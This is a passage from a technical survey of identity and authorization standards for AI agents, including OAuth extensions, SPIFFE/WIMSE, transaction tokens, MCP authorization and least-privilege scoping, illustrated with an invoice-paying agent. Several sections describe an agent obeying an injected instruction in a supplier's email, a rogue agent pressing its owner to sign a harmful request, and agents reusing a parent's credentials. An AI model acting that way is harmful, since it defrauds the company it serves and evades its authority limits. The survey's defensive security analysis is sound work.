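Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but sets no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the path from one exchange to the next. They propose six alternative profiles, which differ in how much of the path each party discloses. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds a similar lack of agreement across kinds of token.

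A third proposal, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), replaces the token at each handoff from one agent to the next but keeps the original `sub` and `act` values and records later changes in another claim. A service that took `act` to mean the current actor, as it does in RFC 8693, would misread such a token.

### Stolen tokens and client secrets

The tokens above are bearer tokens unless the company adds proof of possession. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is one way to do this. It ties an access token to a key pair that the agent's program creates. The login service writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the program sends the token and a fresh signed statement of the request's web address, method and time.

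The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is preparing a similar proof for workload identities, to accompany a Workload Identity Token, the format that SPIFFE's WIT-SVID follows. The sample in Campbell and Schwenkschuster's *Workload Proof Token (WPT)* (2025) contains the address of the receiving service, an expiry time, a unique number, and hashes of the identity token and of the access token sent with it. The hashes stop an attacker from attaching a copied proof to a different access token, and a service that remembers the unique numbers can refuse a proof that has already been used. Kasselman and colleagues warn that proofs of this kind do not bind a message to the encrypted connection that carried it, so someone could still relay the message if the receiver does not check audience and expiry carefully. Neither method helps if the attacker controls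 the program that holds the private key.

In the fourth step of the authorization code grant, the agent's program has to prove to the login service that it is the registered client. Programs have often done this with a fixed client secret, which they have to store and a thief can copy. With SPIFFE client authentication, the program instead presents its SVID, and the login service checks it against the trust domain's bundle. The invoice agent then needs no stored secret at any stage.

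When the program authenticates with a JWT, the token's audience value needs to be handled carefully. IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, a list of work in progress, includes an April 2026 revision of the audience rules for these tokens that fixes a vulnerability in the earlier rules.

### Context along a chain of services

The payment service may look like one system to the agent but consist of several programs. One receives the request, another checks the supplier, and a third writes to the ledger. If the first passes the agent's access token along, every program in the chain can use it. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds such a token in a log or a crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount.

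To prevent that, the receiving program exchanges the access token for a transaction token, which contains Ana's identity, the details of this payment (1,840 euros to the paper supplier), some context about the caller, and a unique transaction number. The ledger program can check the amount against the token. An attacker who copies the transaction token cannot use it as an access token, to make another payment, or to change the amount of this one.

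Transaction tokens work inside a single trust domain. They may describe internal systems that outsiders should not know about, so the company should not send one to its bank. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) summarises a draft that would let the company's authorization server take in the transaction token, remove whatever the bank does not need, and issue a smaller grant for the bank's authorization server.

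### Crossing into another application

Suppose the company keeps its purchase orders in a rented web application that has its own authorization server. The agent could send Ana to that application's approval screen to authorize access. The company's login service would not record the resulting connection, so an administrator checking that service would not know that the agent had access to the orders.

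*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes a three-step method, also known as Cross-App Access, that relies on two applications already using the same login service for single sign-on.

1. Ana signs in, and the agent's application receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The application exchanges that statement at the company's login service for a grant. The grant names Ana, the purchasing application's authorization server as the audience, and the identifier under which that server knows the agent's application.
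3. The application presents the grant to the purchasing application's authorization server, which applies its own rules and issues its own access token.

Ana sees no approval screen in this procedure. An administrator has decided in advance that the agent's application may access the purchase orders on behalf of people like her, and the company can withdraw that permission in one place. This suits a business that already decides which systems its staff may use. But the token is weaker evidence of what Ana wanted, because she may not know the connection exists.

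This method applies the more general method of identity chaining, in which a program exchanges a token for a grant at its own authorization server, then presents the grant to the authorization server in another domain. Identity chaining does not require a sign-in statement or a shared login service, but the second authorization server must trust the first.

### Approval while Ana is away

CIBA (Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication) lets an agent request a person's approval without a browser session between them. Suppose the agent finds a bill for 4,900 euros from a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday, and Ana is on a train. The agent's program sends an approval request to the login service, which notifies Ana on her phone. The program receives a token only if she approves, and she never shares her credentials with the agent.

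Kasselman and colleagues distinguish this from a question in the agent's own window. If the agent displays "Pay this invoice?" and Ana clicks yes, the payment service cannot verify that she did. They therefore want the program to use her answer to obtain a grant from the authorization server before it accesses the payment queue. They also note that CIBA requires the client to start the process. This works poorly when the need for approval arises partway through a task, and an agent that sees nothing wrong with the bill will not ask for approval.

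An early proposal, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, lets the service make that decision. In DeCock's account, the payment service would reject the request and return a signed description of the operation, with the reason it needs approval. The agent's side would pass this unchanged to the login service, which would find the right person to ask and issue a token for that one payment. Since the payment service signs the description, the agent cannot show Ana a harmless-looking description of the payment instead.

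### What was ready in late 2026

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF. A working group may adopt it, revise it for months or years and put it through a last call for comments. The IETF's steering group then decides whether to approve it for publication as an RFC. Drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them. The IETF's (2026) agenda for its July OAuth sessions, the notes from that month's WIMSE meeting and DeCock's August summary show what stage the relevant drafts had reached.

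| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange | Published standard since January 2020 |
| DPoP | Published standard (RFC 9449) |
| CIBA | Final specification of the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect |
| Identity chaining | Approved by the steering group in summer 2026 and on its way to publication |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Working-group draft; the May 2026 revision runs to 22 November |
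| SPIFFE client authentication | Working-group draft, under discussion in July |
| Transaction tokens | Working-group draft; the versions for agents and for crossing domains are individual drafts |
| WIMSE proof token | Working-group draft |
| Transaction Authorization Challenge | Individual draft, under discussion in July |

According to the IETF notes, the WIMSE proof token had made no progress since the group's previous meeting, and its authors hoped to finish before the next one in November. The credential format it depends on was further along, in IETF last call. A company building the invoice agent at this point could use token exchange, DPoP and CIBA, which are finished standards. For the rest, it would have to follow drafts that may still change or rely on its identity vendor to keep up with them.

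### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced. For example, a company sets up an MCP server to provide access to its purchase orders, and any agent that supports the protocol can list the server's tools and call them.

The specification includes optional authorization through OAuth 2.1, a tidied-up successor to OAuth 2.0 that is still a draft. A server that uses it acts as the resource server, and the agent's program is the client. The program looks up which authorization server protects the tools and sends Ana there to approve. It must use PKCE: it sends a hash of a random secret at the start and reveals the secret when it redeems the authorization code, so someone who intercepts the code cannot redeem it. Since its June 2025 revision, the specification has also required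 a server to reject tokens issued for any other service and forbidden it to pass the agent's token on to the systems behind it. A server that needs to call those systems should obtain a separate token, for example by token exchange.

The most obvious weakness is that servers can omit authorization. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which had authentication. A scan finds only servers that outsiders can reach, so it gives little idea of how companies protect internal ones. This scan also dates from the protocol's early days.

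A more lasting weakness is that OAuth protects the server as a whole. Every tool call goes to the same web address, with the tool's name inside the message, so a gateway that checks only the address cannot distinguish "look up an order" from "change a supplier's bank details". A server's programmers can require a different scope for each tool, but the protocol does not do this automatically. If the programmers do not set separate scopes, Ana's approval for looking up orders gives access to every tool on the server. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes the scopes in MCP and in Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents, as coarse-grained for this reason.

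Prakash adds that MCP authorization covers only the last step. If the invoice agent asks the currency agent to call a rate tool, OAuth authenticates the currency agent to the tool's server. The server has no record of how the request came about unless the company adds one, for instance with nested `act` claims. A2A's agent cards, in which agents describe themselves to others, contain identities that nobody has verified.

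### Why authority is hard to narrow over several hops

Attenuation is the rule that each step of delegation may narrow authority but never widen it. If the invoice agent may queue payments and reserve exchange rates, the currency agent should receive at most the authority to reserve rates.

The simplest way to break the rule is to give the second agent the first one's credentials. At the WIMSE meeting in July, a presenter described agents that start sub-agents and let them use the parent's credentials, so every request appears to come from the parent. Other attendees replied that proof of possession should make such sharing difficult and that OAuth already has ways to discourage it. They are right if the parent and the sub-agent are separate programs with separate keys, but the two often run inside one process, where both can use the same key.

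When agents have separate identities and share one login service, attenuation is a subset check. The service issues a second token only if the first agent's token already contains every scope that agent wants to pass on. An agent whose token contains `payments.queue` and `rates.reserve` can therefore pass `rates.reserve` to the currency agent, but a request to pass on `payments.approve` fails.

This works because one organisation defined all the scope strings. Suppose the company replaces its treasury service with an outside currency dealer, whose login service has a single scope, `fx`, that covers quotes, reservations and trades. No program can work out whether `fx` is narrower than `rates.reserve`, so a person has to write a rule that converts one into the other. Since the dealer offers nothing narrower, the rule converts `rates.reserve` into `fx`, and the currency agent can now trade.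 Neither login service has a record that the agent's access widened, because the company's granted only what Ana had allowed and the dealer's granted only what its own policy permits.

The cross-application grant does not solve this problem. Parecki and colleagues let the receiving authorization server decide which scopes to issue. This is reasonable, since no company would let a customer's login service set its access rules, but it means the sending side can only request a limit, not enforce one. According to the WIMSE meeting notes, one participant cautioned that attenuation does not always hold across domains.

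Numbers and conditions are harder to pass between systems than names. Ana's limit of 5,000 euros applies to each payment, but a bank that has only daily limits might store it as 5,000 euros a day, which would block ordinary work, or omit the limit entirely. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may read a document but not send it to anyone outside. If the agent delegates a review or uses a hosted service to process the text, the restriction has to apply there too, but the second system may have no way to express it. They list preserving such restrictions across systems as an open problem in agent access control.

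Transaction tokens only partly limit delegated authority. Kasselman and colleagues describe them as narrower than the access tokens they replace, because each is valid for a single transaction. Prakash objects that the version for agents has no rule for narrowing scope further along the chain, so each program receives the same authority as the one before it. Both descriptions can be true, because the first exchange narrows the authority to one payment, but every later program receives full authority over that payment.

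### A token that agents can narrow themselves

In OAuth, an agent that passes on only part of its authority has to ask an authorization server for a token with fewer permissions. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026, lets the agent narrow the authority itself, without a server. AIP uses a signed JWT for a single hop and Biscuit, an existing token format made of signed blocks, for longer chains. A holder can add a block to a Biscuit token, but altering an earlier block breaks a signature.

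For the Boston bill, the company's system would sign a first block that names the invoice agent, lists the payments and rates tools, and sets a spending limit, a maximum number of delegations and an expiry time. The invoice agent then adds a second block that names the currency agent, keeps only the rates tool, lowers the spending limit and gives a reason, such as "convert dollar invoice". The currency agent sends the whole token to the treasury service, which checks every signature and limit. Because the service evaluates all the blocks together, a block that added the payments tool back would fail. When the work is done, the currency agent can add a block that records the result and cost.

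OAuth token exchange can record the original chain of authorization in nested `act` claims, so Prakash overstates its difference from AIP by claiming that it leaves no such record. The stronger contrast is that in OAuth the authorization server decides whether to preserve the chain, whereas in AIP the token contains it.

Prakash measured the cost on a single Apple laptop.

| Measurement | Result |
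|---|---|
| Checking a single-hop token | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Size of a single-hop token | 356 bytes |
| Growth of a chained token | 340 to 380 bytes for each delegation |
| Checking a chain of five delegations | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Added to an MCP tool call that took 0.301 ms without authentication | 0.222 ms for a single-hop token, 0.180 ms for a chained one |
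| Added when one agent delegated to another, both using the Gemini 2.5 Flash model | 2.35 ms of 2,749 ms, or 0.086% |

The last row averages only ten runs, and the MCP calls all ran locally on the laptop. The results suggest that checking signatures takes almost no time compared with a language model's reply. Prakash did not test an OAuth system, so the figures do not show whether AIP is faster than OAuth in practice. AIP probably saves time by avoiding a network trip to the authorization server at each hop, but none of these tests measured that saving.

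In a security test, AIP rejected all 600 attempts, 100 for each of six attacks. Plain signed JWTs stopped four of the attacks: a call to a tool outside the scope, an expired token, the wrong key and a forged token. They did not stop a delegation beyond the permitted depth or a delegation with no stated reason. AIP defines both of those rules and plain JWTs have no equivalent, so this difference was almost inevitable. Repeating the same attack 100 times also adds little evidence when the check gives the same answer each time.

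Prakash acknowledges several of the limits. A thief can reuse a stolen token until it expires. AIP has no working way to revoke tokens, so it relies on tokens that last less than an hour. The design does not cover an agent misusing a tool it is allowed to use, and the closing block contains only the agent's own account of what it did. The spending ceiling applies to each token, and the service checks that the figure is not negative but does not add up what the agent has spent. With a ceiling of 5,000 on one token, the invoice agent could make several payments of 4,000 unless the payment system keeps its own running total.

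An AIP agent publishes its public keys in a document on a website, signed with the agent's own key. Because the document also supplies the key for checking the signature, attackers who took over the website could put in a new key and sign with it. Only a service that remembered the old key would notice, so Prakash is too confident in arguing that a forged document would fail the signature check.

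AIP also does not solve the currency dealer's problem. It checks that one block is narrower than another by comparing tool names, but the service at the end of the chain decides what those names mean. If the dealer offers a single tool called `fx` that can both quote and trade, the invoice agent cannot pass on permission to quote without also passing on permission to trade.

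## Are existing standards enough, or do agents need a new kind of identity?

SPIFFE and OAuth are older than AI agents, but they suit much of what the invoice agent does. They work less well when ten copies of the agent share one name, or when Ana's limits must apply in another company's systems. Some specialists think the existing standards are enough if they are properly combined and given a few additions, while others think agents differ so much from earlier software that they need a new kind of identity.

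### The case for combining what exists

Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until some condition ends the run. On that definition, the invoice agent, like a payroll program, needs a name, a credential that proves the name, and permission to act. Their draft arranges the necessary functions in layers, which together form an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). This is a conceptual model that a company could implement in one product or several.

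| Layer | What the draft assigns to it |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Exactly one WIMSE identifier per agent, which may be a SPIFFE ID |
| Credentials | Short-lived certificates or signed tokens; static API keys are an "antipattern" |
| Provisioning | SPIFFE or a similar system, after a check of the program and its surroundings |
| Authentication | Mutual TLS, WIMSE proof tokens or signed web requests |
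| Authorization | OAuth and its extensions |
| Monitoring and remediation | Audit logs, and warnings that services send one another |
| Policy and compliance | Left to each organisation |

Lombardo, an identity specialist at AWS and a co-author of the draft, defends this approach in *Assembly Required*. He argues that the field has enough standards but has "an assembly gap". He accepts that agents bring different risks, because they choose their tools while running, routinely cross into other organisations' systems, and often exist for only seconds or minutes. He thinks these risks call for strict use of short-lived credentials and narrow tokens, not a new credential format. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already let customers' programs log in with workload credentials instead of API keys. This is good evidence that existing standards are enough for the lower layers of AIMS,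 but weaker evidence that they are enough for authorization, because a program that calls a model provider directly involves no chain of delegation.

Lombardo admits to gaps, such as approval partway through a task, and expects small additions to fill them. Carleton's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) shows what such an addition might look like. Carleton works at Anthropic but describes the draft as exploratory and not the company's position. The draft deals with platforms that host many agents for one customer, perhaps one for each project or chat channel. The employee who creates an agent usually can't create accounts for it in every system it will use, so all the agents share one credential.

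Under Carleton's proposal, an administrator of the company's purchasing application would approve the platform once. The platform would then sign a short statement for each agent, containing a permanent identifier and properties such as its team or role, and the application would translate those properties into permissions. If a colleague of Ana's created an agent this afternoon, the application would have no record of it until the agent presented its statement, and could log its actions separately from then on. The statement uses a token format that OAuth already supports, which helps Lombardo's case, but the application has to accept whatever the platform asserts about the agent.

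NIST also wants to build on existing standards, and it argues largely from past security failures. Shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad permissions caused serious incidents long before agents existed, and early agent projects are repeating these mistakes. A company can already issue short-lived tokens limited to one service, so it doesn't need to wait for a new protocol. NIST does expect the standards to evolve, and it concedes that agents acting for consumers are harder to identify than agents inside a company.

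### Adoption, monitoring and the security section

The AIMS draft drew some criticism in the WIMSE working group. At the group's June meeting, according to IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer strongly supported the project but thought the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". He could not tell whether the WIMSE parts would work without OAuth, or how the two would interact. In July, according to the IETF notes, one participant withheld support because the draft blurred its definitions. Another doubted that all agents are workloads, and asked whether a program that holds only a client ID and a secret would count as one.

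An assistant that Ana installs on her laptop and runs under her own login is a program, but no platform vouches for it and it has no identity separate from hers. NIST notes that such local agents also make it hard to keep a central register.

Support outweighed the objections, and by 9 September 2026 the group had adopted the individual draft by Kasselman and colleagues, replacing it with a working-group document called draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

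The last individual version, from July, has fairly demanding monitoring rules. Every deployment must keep tamper-evident logs that record at least the agent, the person it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time, and any later withdrawal of access. Services may also subscribe to warnings through the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework. If the company's login service reported that someone had probably stolen the invoice agent's token, the payment service should cut the agent's access without waiting for the token to expire. The required log entries do not include the text the model read, so a log that met the minimum would show a payment to a new bank account but not the email that led to it.

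The draft's security section was blank in early versions, and Otsuka and colleagues still listed it as unwritten in April. The July version has two short paragraphs, one referring to the security advice in each underlying standard and the other to OAuth's best-practice guide and FAPI 2.0, a stricter way of using OAuth for high-security applications. Neither covers an agent that follows all these standards and then obeys an instruction in a supplier's email. Turning a request such as "clear the backlog before Friday" into a list of permissions is also outside the draft's scope. Conventional programs rarely need that step because their programmers decide beforehand what access each one requires.

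NIST's project is at an earlier stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues and invited comments. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which the page uses in place of AI), the centre has released a summary of the comments on a new online resource hub and now reviews feedback as it arrives. NIST's blog post also draws on the comments, and the agency plans another on principles for designing agents. The centre has not yet published a draft project description or decided whether to build a demonstration. The project doesn't yet offer companies step-by-step instructions for an agent's identity, though NIST has separately drafted guidance on managing tokens.

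### The case for a new kind of identity

Otsuka and colleagues compare people with agents on four dimensions. People have bodies that last, stay recognisable from one setting to the next, have fingerprints and faces that others can check, and have legal standing. An agent consists of weights, instructions and credentials, all of which can change. Its working context often resets, its behaviour offers no stable feature to check, and no legal system treats it as a person. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that designers cannot extend the identity systems built for people and must start from first principles.

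Their comparison supports a weaker conclusion. A payroll program also lacks a body and legal standing, and anyone with its files can copy it. SPIFFE's designers dealt with this by anchoring a program's identity in the machine and platform that run it. Otsuka and colleagues rate WIMSE and SPIFFE as the most mature option for authentication. Their argument about copying is stronger. If the agent's private key sits in an ordinary file, a copy of the agent can include the key, and no service can then tell the copy from the original. Preventing this requires hardware that never releases the key. Such hardware is useful for any program, and AIMS already includes it as an option.

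The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, reached a similar view. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, a Kantara group set out to extend its framework of digital identity risks to agents and found that agents needed a separate one. The group's chair, John Fiske, pointed out that people can create agents without any standard procedure for issuing credentials and copy them in large numbers.

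Kantara, like Otsuka and colleagues, started from human identity. Two of the risks it lists, identities left behind after an agent is gone and dormant credentials, are familiar from service accounts. A third, "identity drift", is more specific to agents and occurs when an agent's capabilities grow but its trust and authorization levels stay the same. If the company gave the invoice agent a stronger model and a web browser, the agent could keep its SPIFFE ID and Ana's permission, although she had approved a less capable agent.

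*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) makes a better argument for a new kind of identity, because it compares agents with other software. Operating systems and cloud platforms identify programs by static labels such as user IDs and service accounts. An agent also has a current goal, a model and a set of skills, which can change as it works, so the paper proposes including these in the agent's identity.

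If an agent's name included its goal or context, the name would change whenever they did. The invoice agent's context changes at every turn, so the payment service could not write a rule for its name or follow it through a log. Kasselman and colleagues want the identifier to stay stable for these uses, but they let a credential carry other attributes and let the issuer examine the software and hardware before issuing it. The company could therefore keep one name for the invoice agent and attach the model version beside it. Even if both sides accept this, they still have to agree on which attributes to attach and who should vouch for them.

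### Binding the agent to its owner

Agents may need credentials that also identify whoever answers for them. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, an individual draft by two Huawei engineers (Ni and Liu, 2026), defines a "dual-identity credential" as one that contains the identifiers and public keys of both an agent and its owner, with a cryptographic link to each. Otsuka and colleagues credit the AIMS draft with these credentials, but its July version does not use the term.

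Ni and Liu describe three ways to issue this approval. Ana could sign the agent's request on her own machine, perhaps with a hardware security key, before the agent submits it. A company gateway could inspect and sign requests from many agents. Or the identity server could pause each request and ask the owner to confirm. They warn that a rogue agent might persuade a person like Ana to sign a harmful request, and that an attacker who took over the gateway could forge approval for every agent behind it.

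The delegated token names Ana and the agent together and records what Ana allowed for the next few minutes. The dual-identity credential instead records who is responsible for the agent in general, which could matter to a bank or supplier that wants to know whom to call. It adds less inside the company, and it conflicts with SPIFFE's advice to keep a service owner's name out of an SVID because owners change.

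### Hashes of the model and instructions

Another proposal is to include a hash of the model's weights or the agent's instructions in the agent's credential. Suppose an auditor has read the invoice agent's instructions, and the company has recorded their hash. If the hash in today's credential matches, the agent started with the text the auditor read.

A hash is only as reliable as whoever computed it. If the invoice agent's own program reports the hash, an attacker who altered the program could make it report the old value. If the company rents its model from an outside provider, it doesn't have the weights, so it has to trust the provider to say which model replied.

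Even a genuine match covers only the files that were hashed, not the supplier's email, which arrives later. The company could hash the whole text sent to the model, but that text differs in every run, so there would be no approved hash to compare it with.

With conventional software, a hash can be indirect evidence of what a program will do, because a programmer can read the matching source code. Nobody can read a model's aims from its weights in the same way. A matching hash does show that the model now running is the same one that was tested, so the company can apply the earlier test results to it. How much the company can learn about the agent's aims from those results depends on the tests, since the running model also has any tendency they missed.

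### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, addresses the problem of who computes the hash. It is a protected area of a computer's hardware that other programs on the machine, including the operating system, should not be able to read or alter. The hardware can hash the code loaded into the enclave and sign a report of the result.

1. The payment service sends the agent's program a fresh random number.
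2. The program, running in the enclave, creates a key pair and asks the hardware for a signed report. The report contains the measurement of the program, the random number and a hash of the new public key.
3. The payment service checks the hardware maker's signature and compares the measurement with the value that the company approved.
4. It then accepts requests signed with the matching private key, which never leaves the enclave.

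This would have made a difference in Unit 42's experiment, in which researchers with root access obtained a neighbouring workload's SVID, because an impostor outside the enclave could not produce a report with the right measurement. The payment service would still depend on the hardware maker's design and signing keys, and on the company having approved a sound program.

Engineers disagree about how to send such reports between services. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed several individual drafts on the subject in June 2026, none of which the group had adopted. One draft would put the evidence in new headers on each web request, because a report exchanged when the encrypted connection opens gets no further than the first proxy. At a July presentation of the draft, one participant objected that the evidence has to be tied to the session and mentioned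 a known vulnerability. A presenter replied that every request contains a unique number. Another participant considered the combination of platform evidence and keys very complex.

The enclave protects the agent's program from outside interference, but the program still passes the supplier's messages to the model. If a message contains an injected instruction and the model follows it, the approved program queues the fraudulent payment. The enclave's report is still correct, because the approved code is running on genuine hardware. The same holds if the model pursues a bad goal of its own. An enclave can show that nobody replaced the agent, but it can't rule out either of these causes of harm.

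### Proofs of inference

Inference is the computation that turns a model's input into its output. A proof of inference would let the payment service check that a particular model, given a particular text, produced an instruction such as "pay 1,840 euros to the paper supplier". An enclave that contains the model can sign each output together with hashes of the input and the weights. Purely cryptographic methods don't require trust in the hardware, but for large models they need far more computation than the inference itself.

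Such a proof would catch a provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model, or a tampered program that falsely reported that the model had ordered a payment. It would not show that the input was genuine. A tampered program could make up a supplier's email, give it to the real model and obtain a valid proof of the reply. If the email were genuine but malicious, the proof would confirm that the approved model processed the text and responded by ordering a payment to the attacker. That might help an investigator, provided the company had kept the text as well as the hash.

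### Decentralised identifiers

The previous proposals all rely on some authority, such as the company, the platform or the chip maker. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder creates without asking anyone. The holder publishes a document containing a public key and signs messages with the matching private key. The type of DID determines where the holder publishes the document.

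*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) builds on this tradition. It objects to frameworks that treat an agent's identity as a label assigned by third parties or a reputation score, and proposes a "self-sovereign" identity that includes algorithmic and behavioural fingerprints. One reason it gives is that there is no sure way to tell one agent from thousands of structurally identical ones.

A signature under a DID proves that the signer controls the key now listed for that name. It doesn't establish who the signer is or whether the signer is honest, and an attacker can create thousands of DIDs in a few minutes. A DID doesn't solve the copying problem either, because a copied key works under the same name. Behavioural fingerprints might reveal a crude impostor, but ten faithful copies of the invoice agent would probably have similar fingerprints, and one copy's behaviour might shift because it had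 received a batch of unusual invoices.

To learn more about a DID's holder, a service needs a signed statement from someone it trusts, such as a company confirming that the DID belongs to its invoice agent. The service then relies on an outside authority again, but it can choose which one, which helps when the parties have no authority in common.

### Agents on the open web

Suppose the paper supplier stops emailing its invoices and posts them on a customer website. The invoice agent then has to fetch them from a site whose owner has never exchanged trust bundles with the company. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that SPIFFE depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure that runs a workload, and that agents often work where no such control is shared. Similarly, Reece (2026) notes in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing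 delegation mechanisms assume one trust domain and few hops.

Extensions of existing standards can at least give the agent a name that the site can check. Kasselman and colleagues mention Client ID Metadata Documents, an OAuth draft that uses a web address as the agent's identifier, as one option for login services that support it. The supplier's login service fetches the agent's details from that address, so the company does not have to register the agent first. Another draft would let a service look up the signing keys of an unfamiliar WIMSE trust domain in a similar way. At the July meeting, its presenter agreed that Web Bot Auth, a separate IETF group, is working on the same problem for automated visitors to websites. According to the meeting notes, WIMSE's method for signing web requests is not aligned with that group's work.

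These methods let the site connect the agent to a web domain. That may be enough for the paper supplier, because the company is already a customer and the supplier has its domain on file. The domain is much less informative to a site that has never dealt with `example.com`, since anyone can register a domain cheaply. The site could block a domain whose agents misbehave, but the owner could register another.

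Sites could instead admit agents from a few platforms they recognise, as Carleton's scheme would allow. This might shut out small developers' agents, and Otsuka and colleagues list a "two-tiered web" among the risks of the OpenID Foundation's approach to agents. Trusting an agent through its platform also means trusting that platform's administrators and key management. Commenting on NIST's post, a contributor from the company Hushmesh argued that such dependencies accumulate as agents from different organisations work together, and that this calls for new architecture.

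Consumers' agents pose a simpler problem that none of these proposals solves. If Ana gives a shopping agent her password, the shop receives a valid login and may have no way to know that an agent is using it. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at authenticators that belong to an agent but remain bound to its user, though NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST expects people to keep sharing their credentials until the secure method is also easy.

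## How narrow can an agent's permissions be made?

Whatever kind of identity an agent has, someone must decide what it may do. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) states the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the harm from mistakes and break-ins. If the invoice agent can queue payments but not approve them, someone who takes control of it can't use it to approve them.

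Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because its needs depend on steps the model has yet to choose. Suppose the paper supplier's bill arrives without an order number. The agent might search the mailbox for an earlier message, look through closed purchase orders, or check the warehouse system to see what was delivered. Each route needs different permissions, and nobody knows which one the agent will take when Ana starts it. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a basic difficulty of agent access control because the plan is incomplete when the person hands over authority, so the first grant has to leave room for discovery and still limit what the agent can do later. If the company permits every route, the agent has more access than any single invoice requires, but if it permits only the usual one, the agent gets stuck on unusual invoices.

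Even with a known plan, there may be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that some methods in Google's programming interfaces accept any one of several OAuth scopes, which need not contain one another. Similarly, to check whether the company has already paid a bill, the invoice agent could read either the payment ledger, which also shows salaries, or the bank statements, which also show customer payments. Neither permission is narrower than the other. MiniScope, a research system that selects permissions to cover an agent's proposed plan, makes such choices by giving each permission a weight and finding the combination with the lowest total. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides whether salaries or customer payments are more sensitive.

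### Five places to cut access

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a company can apply least privilege to an agent. For the invoice agent, they might look like this.

| Level | What the company limits | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | Mailbox search, order lookup and payment queue, but no web browser |
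| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No payment until the agent has fetched a purchase order |
| Argument | The values the model fills in | This supplier and this amount |
| Data | How much of a result goes back to the model | The supplier's name, without its full bank details |
| Delegation | What a second agent receives | Exchange rates for the currency agent, and nothing else |

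Companies often do little to narrow permissions at any of these levels. According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, they typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials when they configure it, covering every tool its role might need for any task. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code, and found 6,590 (about 10%) that could do more than their task required.

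### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role and then assigns the role to people or programs. Ana's accounts payable role lets her read the supplier mailbox, look up orders, queue payments and edit supplier records, which she does only to correct the occasional address. Giving the agent the same role is the quickest way to set it up, but the agent could then change a supplier's bank account and pay a bill into it. The agent never needs to edit supplier records, so a separate role without that permission would prevent this and still let it do its work.

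Roles are coarse because they usually permit kinds of action without restricting the details. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives an example from Kubernetes, where a role can let an agent change how many copies of a program run but cannot also stop it from setting the number to zero, which would shut the program down. Similarly, a role that lets the invoice agent queue payments does not limit the amount or the payee.

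Attribute-based access control fills the gap by testing properties of the requester, the action, the resource and the circumstances. For example, the company could let the invoice agent queue a payment only if the amount is at most 5,000 euros, the supplier is in the company's register of approved suppliers, the bank details recorded there have not changed in the last thirty days, and the purchase order is still open. A program called a policy engine evaluates such rules. It takes a request and the relevant facts, and returns an answer such as "allow" or "deny" to the system that enforces it.

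Podala Narasimha adds rules of this kind on top of Kubernetes roles. One set applies only to agents' accounts and blocks requests to delete a program or reduce it to zero copies. Kubernetes itself enforces these rules, so they hold even if an agent gets around the company's gateway with a stolen token. This is a good reason for the company to put Ana's limits in the payment service and not only in the agent's software. The rules still depend on the data they check, so the thirty-day condition does nothing if the register doesn't record when a supplier's details changed.

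### A token for one payment

The attribute rules still allow any payment that fits them. A Rich Authorization Request, the OAuth extension for what *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) calls structured authorization details, can limit the token itself to one payee and one amount. For the paper supplier's bill, the agent's program might ask the login service for a token with these details:

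```
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "supplier_payment",
      "actions": ["queue"],
      "locations": ["https://payments.example.com"],
      "payee": "supplier-0417",
      "amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "1840.00" },
      "purchase_order": "PO-2291"
    }
  ]
}
```

The extension defines the first three fields and lets the payment service define the rest. With this token, the agent cannot pay 1,841 euros or pay anyone else.

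How much protection this gives depends on where the values came from. `supplier-0417` is an entry in the register, so the payment service looks up the bank account itself, and an email announcing a new account has no effect. If the field instead held an account number that the model had copied from the email, the token would authorize a payment to that account. Similarly, if the login service signs whatever the agent's program requests, the token only records the model's choice. The token limits the agent only if the login service checks the details against the purchase order or asks Ana.

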